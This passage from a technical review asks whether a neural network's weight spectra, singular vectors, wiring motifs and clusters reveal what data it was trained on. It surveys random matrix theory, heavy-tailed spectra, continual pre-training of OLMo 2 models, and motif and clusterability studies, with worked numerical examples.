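An eigenvalue well above 2.25 in such a matrix would suggest that training had put it there. The absence of one is weaker evidence that training left no signal, because noise can hide a signal. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) treats a trained matrix as a signal plus random noise and uses a known formula for how the noise changes the signal's eigenvalues. In the example with q = 1/4 and v = 1, a signal that would have an eigenvalue of 1 on its own appears at 2.5, just above the noise's upper edge of 2.25. A signal with an eigenvalue of 0.5 or less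 stays within the range of the noise.

Noise also shifts the observed directions away from the true ones. Nishikawa and colleagues simulated matrices with noise of variance 1 and two signals, of strengths 3 and 2. The squared cosine between the true and observed directions, which is 1 for a perfect match, was about 0.94 for the stronger signal and 0.86 for the weaker one.

### Phases of training

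The best-known attempt to interpret weight spectra is Martin and Mahoney's *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They computed the eigenvalues of WᵀW for layers of many published image networks and of smaller networks they trained themselves. In small or old networks, most eigenvalues followed the Marchenko–Pastur law and a few lay beyond its upper edge. In nearly all the large modern networks they examined, the eigenvalues tailed off gradually, with no clear boundary between noise and signal.

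Martin and Mahoney arrange these shapes into what they call 5+1 phases of training. The extra phase is a pathology that they could produce with an extreme penalty on large weights.

| Phase | Spectrum |
|---|---|
| Random-like | Close to the Marchenko–Pastur law |
| Bleeding-out | Some eigenvalues slip just past the upper edge |
| Bulk+spikes | A few eigenvalues stand clearly apart |
| Bulk-decay | The edge itself starts to blur into a tail |
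| Heavy-tailed | Eigenvalues of all sizes, with no boundary |
| Rank-collapse | One or a few eigenvalues dominate and most of the rest vanish |

Martin and Mahoney describe a heavy tail by a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues λ falls in proportion to λ^(−α). Doubling λ divides the density by 4 if α is 2 and by 16 if α is 4, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. They attribute the tail to correlations that the weights acquire at every scale during training, and they call the process heavy-tailed self-regularisation because it seems to keep a network from overfitting without an added penalty.

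If the weights acquire these correlations from the data, the tail might work as a signature. Batterman and Woodward (2025) provide some support for the premise in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, where they argue that image networks succeed because they learn complex correlations between the pixels of real images. They describe earlier researchers' photographs of trees, rocks and a stream, in which contrast fell with spatial frequency as a power law, so the statistics looked the same at every magnification.

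But Batterman and Woodward take this to be a property of visual images in general. If weights get their tail from it, a network trained on pictures of dogs and one trained on pictures of cars would have much the same tail, and we could tell from the tail only that the training data were images.

Martin and Mahoney's own experiment also shows that the phases are a poor guide to the training data. They trained a small version of the image network AlexNet on CIFAR-10 many times, changing only the batch size. As they reduced it from 500 examples per step to 2, the spectra of the fully connected layers changed continuously from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images rose. With the same images and architecture, the spectra varied with how the network was trained and, to some extent, with how well it was trained.

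### How much of a trained matrix is still random

*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) questions both the amount of structure in trained weights and the power law. Its main example is a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on CIFAR-10. After training, most singular values of the second hidden layer still fit a slightly adjusted Marchenko–Pastur curve, and some larger ones lie beyond it.

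Since the shape of a spectrum depends on the type of random matrix, Thamm and colleagues added a test that does not. In a wide class of random matrices, neighbouring singular values seldom nearly coincide. If s is the gap between two neighbours and the average gap is scaled to 1, the gaps follow

P(s) = (πs/2) e^(−πs²/4).

They tested 22 layers from small networks and from published versions of AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, and could not reject this formula for any layer at the usual 5% level.

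Thamm and colleagues then examined the singular vectors. In a random matrix with 512 columns, the 512 entries of each vector follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√512, or 0.044. Most vectors of the trained layer were consistent with this distribution. Only those belonging to the largest singular values clearly departed from it, so the researchers conclude that learned information probably lies there. A later study of feedforward and convolutional networks, *Random matrix theory analysis of neural network weight matrices*, also finds significant deviations only at the largest singular values.

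Finally, they estimated α separately along successive stretches of the tail. A true power law would give a steady value, but in most of their networks the estimate kept drifting. Nishikawa and colleagues likewise rejected a power law for the fully connected layers of an AlexNet they had trained on CIFAR-10. These results are consistent with training producing large singular values, but they are evidence against describing those values with a single exponent.

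The rest of the matrix may not be noise, because weights that look random can still contain information. Thamm and colleagues give an example in which a network with random weights labels some data, and a second network of the same design learns to reproduce the labels perfectly. The second network's weights could pass every test of randomness, even though they contain what it learned. Thamm and colleagues think their approach works for image classification because the rule a network learns there fits into a few strong directions. Language may be different. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), a random matrix analysis of transformers, disputes that only the largest singular values are important.

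### Where heavy tails come from

Recent theories try to explain the tails, and in most of them the training data are at most one cause among several.

Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, start from the noise in training. Each step uses only a few examples, so each includes a random error. They show that random errors push singular values apart. The push on a value σ_k from another value σ_j is proportional to

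σ_k / (σ_k² − σ_j²).

The repulsion term is 5.1 for singular values of 2 and 1.9, but only 0.67 for 2 and 1. Singular values that are close together therefore repel each other strongly, and a spectrum would spread out even if the training data contained no pattern to learn. In a small network, the theory predicted the eight largest singular values well for about 300 steps, and then its predictions started to deviate.

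Olsen and colleagues also claim to explain the power-law tail, but their formula does not produce one. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, they derive a density of singular values proportional to

σ^((m−n+1)/2) e^(−cσ²),

where c is a constant. For large σ, the exponential factor makes this fall faster than any power law. They report that the formula predicts far too few values in the tail, which they put down to their assumption that the noise is equally strong in all directions. The shape of the formula is probably part of the problem.

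*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) argues that the data alone do not explain the heavy tails found in networks. A popular hypothesis is that large datasets have heavy-tailed correlations and pass them on to the network. If this were the full explanation, different architectures trained on the same dataset should have similar exponents, but published measurements show that they do not.

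Their own model has three independent causes of heavy tails: correlations in the data, a low "temperature" (little randomness is left late in training), and low eigenvector entropy (the structure of the model restricts the directions its eigenvectors can take). For weight matrices, the model predicts a power law cut off by an exponential, proportional to λ^(−α) e^(−βλ), which may help explain why a plain power law often fits badly. Since all three causes can make the tail heavier, one cannot infer the correlations in the data from a heavy tail without knowing the other two.

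Whatever their origin, heavy tails do seem to be related to how good a network is. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derive a score that requires only the last layer's weights. With its one adjustable constant at the best setting, the score is a fixed number plus

½ ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues),

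where the eigenvalues are those of WᵀW. Eigenvalues of 4 and 1 have an arithmetic mean of 2.5 and a geometric mean of 2, so this part is 0.11. It would be 0 if the eigenvalues were equal. Wilson and colleagues report that the score strongly predicts the test performance of published image networks and of the Pythia and Qwen3.5 language models. Their theory also implies that there is a best degree of heaviness, so a heavier tail is not always an improvement.

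The score depends only on singular values, so rotating the singular vectors would not change it. Its derivation also drops a term that depends on the training labels, on the grounds that the term cancels in comparisons between models trained on the same dataset. The score can therefore help rank such models, but it cannot show which dataset they share.

### Further training on four kinds of text

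Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, come closest to separating the role of the singular values from that of the singular vectors in large language models. They studied continual pre-training, in which developers train a finished general model further on a large amount of specialised text, using OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 or 13 billion weights. They trained several versions of the 1-billion-weight model from scratch on 20 to 400 billion tokens of web text. They took longer-trained versions from the OLMo developers, who had used 4 trillion tokens for the 1- and 7-billion-weight models and 5 trillion for the 13-billion-weight model. They also analysed released checkpoints with 32 billion weights.

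They then trained one copy of each model on mathematics, another on instructions and answers, another on computer code, and another on more web text. Most copies received 20 billion tokens, but those with 13 billion weights received 10 billion. The starting weights and training settings were the same for each domain, so differences between copies of one model should come mainly from the material. Repetition also differed, because the mathematics collection held only about 10 billion tokens, so training on 20 billion meant going through it twice.

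The singular values hardly changed in any of the domains. To test whether the small remaining changes mattered, Borodin and colleagues put the old spectrum back. They decomposed each attention and feedforward matrix before and after the mathematics training and combined the old singular values with the new singular vectors:

W_test = U_new S_old V_newᵀ.

The models solved the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark about as accurately as before the swap, so what they had gained from the mathematics training was not in the singular values. The researchers conclude that models adapt to a domain mainly through the singular vectors. They report this swap only for mathematics and GSM8K, so for the other domains the conclusion depends on how similar the spectra look.

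The singular values are still essential to the model. When Borodin and colleagues shuffled all of them, so that strong directions became weak and weak ones strong, performance dropped almost to zero. Shuffling only those in the bulk of the spectrum did little harm. Performance depends on pairing the large singular values with the right directions, but further training can change the directions without changing the values.

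### Why directions move more easily than strengths

Part of this result may come from geometry rather than anything specific to mathematics. When two singular values are close, a small change to the matrix can rotate their singular vectors a long way. For example, adding 0.01 to each zero in the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) moves the singular values from 1.01 and 1 to 1.016 and 0.994, a change of less than 1%, but rotates the singular vectors by 32 degrees. If the original matrix has singular values 2 and 1 instead, the same addition rotates the vectors by only 0.6 degrees.

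Large weight matrices have thousands of singular values, many close together. Almost any small change to the weights will therefore show more in the vectors than in the values, whether it comes from mathematics, web text or random noise. Further training makes only small changes. Borodin and colleagues started it at a tenth of the original peak learning rate and reduced the rate to zero. For the models already trained on 4 trillion tokens, it added only 0.5% more text.

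The researchers also found that the singular vectors that rotated most belonged to narrow peaks in the spectrum, where many singular values lie close together. They suspect that these peaks help a model adapt to new domains, but the same geometry means that vectors with closely spaced singular values would rotate most under any disturbance. Adding random noise of the same size as the weight change would show how much rotation to expect from the close spacing alone.

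### Attention heads that respond to one domain

Comparisons between domains are less open to this objection, because crowding affects all copies of a model alike. Borodin and colleagues made these comparisons for individual attention heads, the parallel units in each attention layer, which have their own small query, key and value matrices. The smallest model has 256 heads, 16 in each of its 16 layers. For each head, the researchers measured the absolute cosine between the singular vectors before and after further training to see how well they agree.

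Further training on web text, which resembled the original training data, rotated the heads less than training on mathematics or instructions did. In models pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens, some heads changed a lot in every domain, while others changed mainly in one, such as mathematics. In a model pre-trained on only 20 billion tokens, the changes were spread more evenly. How much a particular head rotated therefore depended on the new data only after long pre-training.

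To test whether these heads matter for mathematics, the researchers reset heads, one after another, to their state before the further training and tracked accuracy. They compared several ways of ranking the heads. For each ranking, the table gives the area between the accuracy curves for resetting heads in descending and in ascending order. A larger area means the ranking better separates important heads from unimportant ones, and 0 means it is no better than chance.

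| Ranking of heads by | 1 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when resetting each head alone | 19.1 | 5.0 |
| Rotation under mathematics compared with web text | 11.7 | 5.1 |
| Size of weight change under mathematics compared with web text | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| Rotation under mathematics | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Size of weight change under mathematics | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Poor fit of a power law to the original spectrum | 0.9 | 1.1 |

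In the smaller model, comparing the rotation with the rotation that web text causes makes it more than twice as useful as a guide. This suggests that heads that respond specifically to mathematics do contribute to it. In the larger model, the gain is modest. The ranking by spectrum is almost useless, but the comparison is unfair because the spectrum was measured before the model was trained on the mathematics data.

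The size of the weight change, which does not depend on singular vectors, is about as good a guide as the directions, so the table does not show that directions are better than other measures of change. Having a reference model trained on ordinary text helps most.

A domain-specific rotation in the heads might show what kind of text a model was trained on, even if it contributes little to the model's ability in that domain. In the model with 7 billion weights, the researchers could reset up to 60% of the heads without a significant loss in mathematical accuracy, and resetting about 15% improved accuracy by up to 4%. In the released model with 32 billion weights, GSM8K accuracy improved even when they reset all the heads. Any mathematical ability that model gained from further training must therefore have been in its other weights, such as the feedforward layers.

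### What long pre-training does to the spectrum

The singular values changed much more during the original pre-training. At the start, the spectra followed the Marchenko–Pastur law. After 20 billion tokens, the spectra of the attention heads had begun to develop a power-law tail, as Martin and Mahoney's theory predicts. From 100 billion tokens on, the spectra of many heads broke up into several narrow peaks with isolated large values, and neither law described them well. The spectra of the feedforward layers stayed closer to a power law, but that fit also worsened during training.

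The models improved over the same period, so if a good power-law fit were a sign of quality, the models trained on 400 billion tokens should have fitted better than those trained on 20 billion. Borodin and colleagues conclude that a power-law tail is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. Their evidence supports the claim that a tail is not sufficient more than the claim that it is necessary, because they did not prevent a tail from forming to see whether performance suffered.

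These spectra contain information about how long a model was trained, but that information is hard to summarise. The largest singular values and the overall size of the weights rose until about 100 billion tokens and then fell, so the same value can occur both early and late in training. All the models come from one family and were trained with one optimiser, so the peaks may be a feature of OLMo 2 and not of well-trained language models in general.

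### Strengths for how well, directions for what

A simple interpretation is that singular values reflect how well a network was trained, while singular vectors reflect what it was trained on. The batch-size experiment, the last-layer score and the swapped spectra all fit this interpretation, as does the method described earlier that estimates the mix of fine-tuning data from the direction the weights moved.

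The division fails, however, when networks learn different data from scratch. Nishikawa and colleagues trained three types of network on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, using the same optimiser, learning rate and number of passes for both datasets, and counted the singular values above the range expected from noise. They counted with two methods, which largely agree, and the table shows the results from one.

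| Network and layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, layer 1 | 51 | 226 |
| Fully connected network, layer 2 | 20 | 95 |
| Fully connected network, layer 3 | 10 | 61 |
| LeNet, second convolutional layer | 28 | 51 |
| LeNet, first fully connected layer | 53 | 138 |
| AlexNet, third convolutional layer | 42 | 85 |
| AlexNet, fifth convolutional layer | 47 | 49 |
| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | 10 | 10 |

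In most layers, the network trained on photographs has far more large singular values than the one trained on digits. Someone who knew the architecture and training procedure could probably use these counts to tell the two datasets apart without looking at the singular vectors.

The counts seem to reflect how complicated the task is. Photographs of animals and vehicles vary more than handwritten digits, so a network may need more directions to classify them. The counts in AlexNet's first fully connected layer may be equal because both datasets have ten categories, and ten directions may be enough for a layer near the output. A different dataset with ten categories of similar difficulty might well produce the same counts. As in the linear network, two datasets can share a spectrum even if they are otherwise unrelated.

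Borodin and colleagues' result does not contradict this. Their models' spectra had already formed during training on trillions of tokens of general text, and a little specialised text did not change them. The singular values may therefore carry some information about the original training data and almost none about data added later.

Singular vectors can distinguish datasets with the same singular values, but they are harder to compare. If models from one base share most of their main singular vectors, as the work on shared subspaces suggests, only their small deviations from these shared directions can reveal their training data. If models are trained from different seeds, an analyst can directly compare their singular vectors only at the network's input and output, as in the linear network.

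A shared base model can serve as the common reference for the hidden layers, as it did for the attention heads. An analyst who has only one unfamiliar model can compare the singular values of its hidden layers with the Marchenko–Pastur law, but has no similar standard for interpreting the singular vectors.

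## Whether wiring patterns depend on the training data

Treating a network as a wiring diagram helps an analyst compare the hidden layers of two networks that started from different weights, because reordering the hidden units does not change the diagram. Random wiring also provides a baseline, much as the Marchenko–Pastur law does for spectra.

### Counting motifs

To find network motifs, the small wiring patterns that are unusually common, researchers count a pattern in the real network, count it again in many random networks with the same numbers of units and links, and compute a Z-score:

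Z = (observed count − mean count in random networks) / standard deviation of the random counts.

Suppose a network has three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs, with three links into the hidden layer and three out of it. One pattern to count is the chain, a path from an input through a hidden unit to an output. The number of chains through a hidden unit is its number of incoming links multiplied by its number of outgoing links. If the first unit has two of each, the second has one of each and the third has none, there are 4 + 1 = 5 chains. Placing the same number of links at random gives 3 chains on average, with a standard deviation of 1.06, so the Z-score is (5 − 3)/1.06 = 1.9. If the first unit's two outgoing links came from the third unit instead, there would be only one chain, and the Z-score would be −1.9.

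This calculation fails for a fully connected network. With all nine links in each layer, the example would have 27 chains, and so would every random network of the same size. The standard deviation would be zero and the Z-score undefined. Researchers therefore delete the weak links first, and how they do this affects the counts.

Deleting weak links leaves more links on units with large weights. A unit with k incoming links has k(k − 1)/2 pairs of converging links, so two units with four incoming links each have 12 pairs in total, while a unit with seven and a unit with one have 21. If the surviving links are spread more unevenly than chance would produce, converging pairs will therefore look like a motif, a pattern more common than chance predicts, whatever the network has learned. In a ReLU network, the unevenness may not affect the function, because scaling a unit's incoming weights up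 and its outgoing weights down by the same factor can change which links survive without changing what the network computes.

### Two artificial datasets

In *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019) asked whether motifs depend on the data. They trained a small ReLU network, with layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 units, on two artificial datasets. In the first, each example consists of 31 answers to branching questions, such as whether a living thing moves and, if it does, whether it swims. In the second, the 31 features fall into four separate groups, and each example activates one group. Both tasks have four classes, and the network learned both perfectly.

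They also compared three initialisations. One drew small random weights, another (orthogonal) used random matrices that do not favour any direction, and the third (Glorot) scaled random weights according to the size of each layer. For each initialisation, the network started from the same weights on both datasets.

The training data had little effect on patterns of four units. The same two patterns had the highest Z-scores with every initialisation and on both datasets. One was the diamond, in which one unit links to two others that both link to a fourth, and the other was a pattern the authors call bi-parallel. With the orthogonal and Glorot initialisations, both patterns already stood out before training.

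Patterns of six units differed between datasets and initialisations, but Zambra and colleagues could not tell whether the differences came from the data, the starting weights or noise in training. They show one profile for each combination of dataset and initialisation, and do not measure how much a new seed would change it. They also say that the layered architecture alone may make some of the four-unit patterns common.

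Their cut-off adds another uncertainty. For each initialisation, they pooled the weights from before and after training, fitted a bell curve to them, and deleted every weight where the curve was at least 55% of its peak height. For a perfect bell curve, this removes about 73% of the weights. Because the cut-off is shared, a network whose weights grow during training has fewer links before training than after. With the small random weights, the untrained network had flatter Z-scores, which may be because it had fewer links and not because it lacked structure.

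The paper concludes that learning is the main influence on the final wiring and that initialisation can strongly bias it. The evidence for the effect of initialisation is better, since the favoured four-unit patterns were visible before training.

### 350 networks for one flight task

In *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2025) trained 350 networks that differed only in their starting weights, to account for random variation. Each network learned to work out which forces and body movements would take a simulated hawkmoth from one position to another. Each began with about 330,000 weights. The researchers pruned it in rounds, deleting the smallest weights and retraining the rest, until 98% were gone.

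They compared each pruned network with 1,000 random ones that had the same number of units and links in each layer. At 98% pruning, every pattern they counted had an average Z-score of roughly 10 or more in absolute value. Chains were much rarer than in the random networks, while converging links, diverging links and two four-unit patterns were much more common. The same patterns tended to be common or rare across the 350 networks, and the scores generally became more extreme as pruning progressed.

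The counts may contain an error. For one network, the paper gives 64,249 pairs of converging links and 64,182 triples. Under the paper's counting rule, a network with about 1,200 units and that many pairs would have at least 187,000 triples.

Zahn and colleagues suggest that motifs may encode a network's function. Training seems to have produced the patterns, because removing the smallest weights from a network of independent random weights would leave links in random places, with Z-scores near zero. But the agreement between networks is not evidence that the flight task left a signature, because all 350 also shared an architecture, a training procedure and a pruning rule, any of which could have produced the same motifs. A mix of strong and weak units would alone make converging and diverging links common on almost any task.

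A comparison with a second task is missing. If the same architecture were trained and pruned in the same way to recognise digits, clearly different Z-scores would mean that the motifs depend on the task. The 350 flight networks would be a good reference for this test because they show how much the scores vary between random starts.

### Dividing a network into clusters

Motifs describe the wiring among a few units at a time. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) measured how well a whole network divides into groups of units with strong links within groups and weak links between them. They used the absolute value of each weight as the strength of its link, so they did not need to delete weak links before measuring.

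Their measure is the normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ_i (strength of the links leaving cluster i) / (total link strength of the units in cluster i).

A link inside a cluster counts twice in the denominator, once for each of its ends. Suppose two clusters each have internal links with a total strength of 4, and the links between the clusters have a total strength of 1. Each cluster contributes 1/(2 × 4 + 1) = 1/9, so the n-cut is 2/9, or about 0.22. A lower n-cut means a cleaner division.

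Finding the exact best division would take too long, so the researchers used spectral clustering. This method uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph to place strongly linked units close together, then groups nearby units. They set the number of clusters to 12, which makes 12 the highest possible n-cut. Untrained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each scored 10.2 to 10.4, so about 86% of a typical cluster's link strength led out of it.

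For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network 50 times and clustered each result. Shuffling preserves the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. The table shows the average n-cuts of networks trained on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothes, with the averages for their shuffled versions in parentheses. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step.

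| Training | Digits | Clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.02 (10.17) | 9.88 (10.08) |
| Dropout | 9.97 (10.30) | 9.70 (10.05) |
| Pruning | 8.88 (9.18) | 8.69 (9.03) |
| Dropout and pruning | 8.35 (9.25) | 8.11 (9.13) |

Every network in the table had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled versions, so the n-cut depends on how the weights are arranged. Pruning lowered the n-cut by 1.1 to 1.6. Dropout lowered it by over 0.5 in pruned networks and by less in unpruned ones. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, found a much clearer effect of dropout on these two datasets than on CIFAR-10, where the n-cuts varied widely.

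The data had a smaller effect, with networks trained on clothes scoring 0.14 to 0.27 lower than those trained on digits. This difference can still be reliable. In a repeat with ten clusters and ten networks per dataset, all with dropout and pruning, the average scores were 6.69 for digits and 6.46 for clothes, with standard deviations of 0.04. Both datasets contain the same number of greyscale images of the same size, and the training procedure was the same, so the difference is a signature of the data in the strict sense.

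Only someone who knows the training procedure can use this signature. Among pruned networks, those trained on digits with dropout had a lower n-cut than those trained on clothes without dropout, so an analyst who did not know about the dropout would misidentify the dataset.

### What the clusters depend on

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they squeezed two digits side by side into one image. In one version, both digits were the same, and the network had to name that digit. In the other, the digits were chosen independently, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could process each half of the image separately before combining the results.

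For pruned networks, the average n-cut was 0.11 below that of the shuffled versions when the paired digits were the same, and 0.72 below when they were independent. With pictures of clothes, the gap grew only from 0.35 to 0.41. Matching and independent pairs were drawn from the same collection of pictures, so the change in the gap must come from how the pictures were paired and labelled. The wiring therefore seems to reflect the structure of the problem as well as the kind of picture.

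Another test gave less support to the idea. The researchers mixed digits with images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If separate parts of the network had handled the two kinds of image, the mixture should have produced a lower n-cut than either kind alone. Instead, pruned networks had an average n-cut of 7.36 on lines, 8.88 on digits, and 7.96 or 8.26 on the mixtures, depending on how the two kinds shared the labels. The gap between lines and digits still shows that changing the data can affect clustering about as much as pruning does.

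Clusters can also form when the training data has no meaningful content. Networks that failed to learn 60,000 images of random noise with random labels were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. But when the researchers reduced the set to 3,000 images and trained for longer, networks without dropout memorised all the labels, and their n-cut after pruning was 8.75. This is between the scores for clothes and digits, so a low n-cut shows that a network has learned something but may not show whether it was trained on pictures or noise.

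Architecture and starting weights had larger effects. Among six published networks trained on ImageNet, the n-cut ranged from 2.91 for Inception-V3 to 7.90 for ResNet-18. The researchers attribute Inception's low score to its modular design. In another experiment, they randomly divided the hidden units into ten groups before training, then strengthened the initial links within each group and weakened the others. After training on digits and pruning, the average n-cut was 5.75 instead of 8.88, with almost the same accuracy. The random grouping had survived training and looked like strong organisation.

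The results for fully connected networks also did not carry over well to small convolutional networks. After pruning, no convolutional network trained on digits or clothes was more clustered than every one of its shuffled versions.

### Harder data, more wiring

Several studies connect wiring with the difficulty of the data. *Neural networks adapting to datasets* (2020) describes networks that learn their own size and connections. All their links started at the same strength, so random differences in starting strength could not determine which survived. On easier datasets, the networks dropped a larger fraction of their links and kept fewer units.

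*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) reports a similar pattern for networks trained with a penalty on the resources they use. Under the same penalties, networks trained on MNIST digits became sparse, while those trained on photographs from CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, stayed much denser. The networks for the two photograph datasets were similar in size, partly because the training objective adjusts for the number of classes. Much like the counts of large singular values, the amount of wiring may therefore distinguish networks trained on digits from those trained on photographs, but not networks trained on different sets of photographs.

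In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) examined whether task difficulty affects the roles of weight size and sign. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units to tell two kinds of image apart. For digits, they chose an easy pair (0 and 7) and a hard pair (7 and 9) based on how similar the images look. They trained 100 networks on each pair, then altered the weights without retraining.

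One alteration, called binarisation, replaced every positive weight with 1 and every negative weight with −1. Networks for the easy pair still worked well, but those for the hard pair fell to roughly chance. Binarisation can harm a network by making weak connections as strong as the others. For example, a unit with weights 2, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 outputs 1.7 when all its inputs are 1. After binarisation, the three negative weights outweigh the positive one, so the sum is 1 − 3 = −2 and ReLU gives zero.

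As expected, the accuracy of the hard-pair networks rose sharply at a certain point as the researchers removed more of the smallest weights before binarising. In another test, they kept the sign of every weight but shuffled the sizes among the positive weights and among the negative ones. The easy-pair networks again stayed accurate, but accuracy fell to chance when the shuffling also moved the signs.

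Jankowski and colleagues then repeated the tests for all pairs of digits. The drop in accuracy from binarisation and the drop from shuffling had a rank correlation of 0.96. The researchers propose using these drops in accuracy as a measure of task complexity. The correlation shows that the two tests agree, but not that either matches an independent measure of difficulty.

These tests reveal a difference that doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy, since the original networks scored above 98% on every pair of digits. But they require labelled test images, so someone who has only the weights cannot run them. Measuring how much the weights vary is simpler and requires no images, but the results were inconsistent. The weights varied less in the easy-pair networks than in the hard-pair networks for digits, but more for clothes.

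### The same wiring with a different function

Even a reliable wiring pattern may reveal little about what a network does. For example, a ReLU unit with weights 1 and 1 responds when either of its two inputs is on, while one with weights 1 and −1 responds only when the first is on and the second is off. The two units look identical in a wiring diagram that leaves out the signs of the weights, as Zahn and colleagues' counts and Filan and colleagues' clusters do.

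Krauss, Zankl and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of structure and dynamics in three-neuron motifs*, examined this gap in every network of three neurons that can link to each other and to themselves with weights of −1, 0 or 1. Ignoring the order of the neurons, there are 3,411 such networks. Each neuron is either on or off, so a network has eight states, and its weights determine the probability of moving from any state to any other.

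For every pair of networks, the researchers counted how many of the nine weights differed under the best matching of neurons, and measured how much the tables of probabilities differed. These two distances were only very weakly correlated, so networks with similar wiring often behaved quite differently. A network's behaviour was strongly related to its balance of positive and negative links, but not to how many links it had.

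These networks were untrained, had loops, and were studied in isolation, so the result may not apply to large networks in which signals flow only forward. But it agrees with Jankowski and colleagues' finding that the arrangement of signs is essential, so keeping the signs in motif counts, as Zambra and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution.

Biologists have answered the same objection by adding information to the diagram. *Colored motifs reveal computational building blocks in the C. elegans brain* (2010) acknowledges that the shape of a motif does not show how a worm uses it. The study labels each neuron as a sensory neuron, a motor neuron or one that connects other neurons, and several labelled motifs stand out. In an artificial network, only the input and output units come with such labels, so an analyst would have to work out the roles of the hidden units.

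In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters of units found in a network's wiring matter to its performance, and whether the units in a cluster respond to similar features of the input. They report that grouping units by the weights alone can produce clusters that pass both tests. Wiring is therefore related to function in trained networks, but this does not show that different training data produce different clusters.

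There is also some reason to doubt that training on a single task favours motifs. *Higher-Order Networks Representation and Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that simulated networks that evolved towards a fixed goal had less significant motifs and were less modular. Most artificial networks also train towards a fixed objective, so the strong motifs in the flight networks may owe more to pruning than to the demands of flight. This is only a suggestion, because evolution differs from gradient-based training.

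### Wiring in language models

Jankowski and colleagues' study is the only one of these that examined a language model. They used a version of DistilBERT, with about 65 million weights, that others had fine-tuned to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They altered six of its layers one at a time. Binarising an early layer, which keeps only the signs of its weights, made the model much worse, but the model still worked well when they binarised one of the last layers. They point out that an error near the input passes through every later layer, and that connections that bypass a layer may protect the model from damage to that layer.

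This experiment used one model and one task, so it does not show how the roles of size and sign at different depths depend on the data. The comparison of easy and hard data used only networks with a single hidden layer.

Motif counts are also harder to define for a transformer. Its attention layers compute new link strengths between tokens for each text, so the weights do not specify a single wiring diagram for those links. The query-key matrices used to compute them are fixed, and their symmetry reflects the training objective. Some attention heads change mainly in response to one kind of text. Neither result involves counting motifs or clusters. Borodin and colleagues' copies of OLMo 2, which differ mainly in the text used for further training, would suit a test of whether those counts depend on the training data.

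## Whether a signature can be read in an unfamiliar network

Most of the scores so far come from testing models on networks similar to those they were trained on, so they don't show whether the models also work on networks with other training data and architectures. A meta-classifier that identifies a network's training dataset can only choose among the datasets it was trained to recognize. Eilertsen and colleagues' classifiers cover five datasets, so they would have to pick one of those five even for a network trained on photographs of birds.

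### Ranking networks from other collections

Accuracy is easier to test across collections because it can be measured for every image classifier. The predictors that Unterthiner and colleagues trained could still rank networks by accuracy when the networks had been trained on other datasets. A predictor trained only on their very small networks also ranked much larger ResNets fairly well.

Ranking networks by accuracy is less demanding than predicting the accuracy itself. If three networks have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and a predictor gives 30%, 35% and 40%, the order is perfect, but R² is −17.6 because every prediction is far too low. Some of the ranking may also be easy, because many of the small networks never did better than guessing, and a network that has learned almost nothing probably looks different from one that has learned a lot.

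Success at ranking is also little evidence of whether a reader could name the data. A predictor can carry over from one dataset to another only if it relies on features of the weights that mean the same thing for both, and Unterthiner and colleagues were looking for such features. A reader needs features that differ between datasets to name the data.

### Generators that copy their training networks

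A reader can also fail on unfamiliar networks because it has memorised the familiar ones. In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found strong signs of memorisation in a related kind of system, which learns from a collection of trained networks and then generates weights for new ones. They tested four such methods and, for each generated network, looked for the most similar network in the collection.

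One method, HyperDiffusion, generates small networks that each encode a three-dimensional shape. It had learned from 2,749 networks, and any two of them were more than 50 apart in straight-line distance. Yet 94.4% of the networks it generated lay within 10 of one of them. Another method was a version of Hyper-Representations that also generates weights. Its new networks gave the same answers as their nearest training network on 98.5% of the test images, while the training networks agreed with their own nearest neighbours on only 75.6%. (Both figures use the training networks as the method's decoder rebuilds them.)

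For three of the four methods, adding random noise to an existing network worked about as well as generating a new one, judged by how good and how different the results were. The fourth, p-diff, which generates part of an image network, did better than noise, but averaging 16 of its training networks gave much the same result. Those networks all came from consecutive steps of a single training run, so p-diff was probably blending near-identical examples.

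*Position*, a 2026 paper arguing that researchers should treat weights as data to generate, is more optimistic. It notes that recent methods can produce weights on demand that often perform as well as fine-tuned ones. Good performance does not rule out copying, however, because a copy of a good network also performs well, at least on the task the original was trained for.

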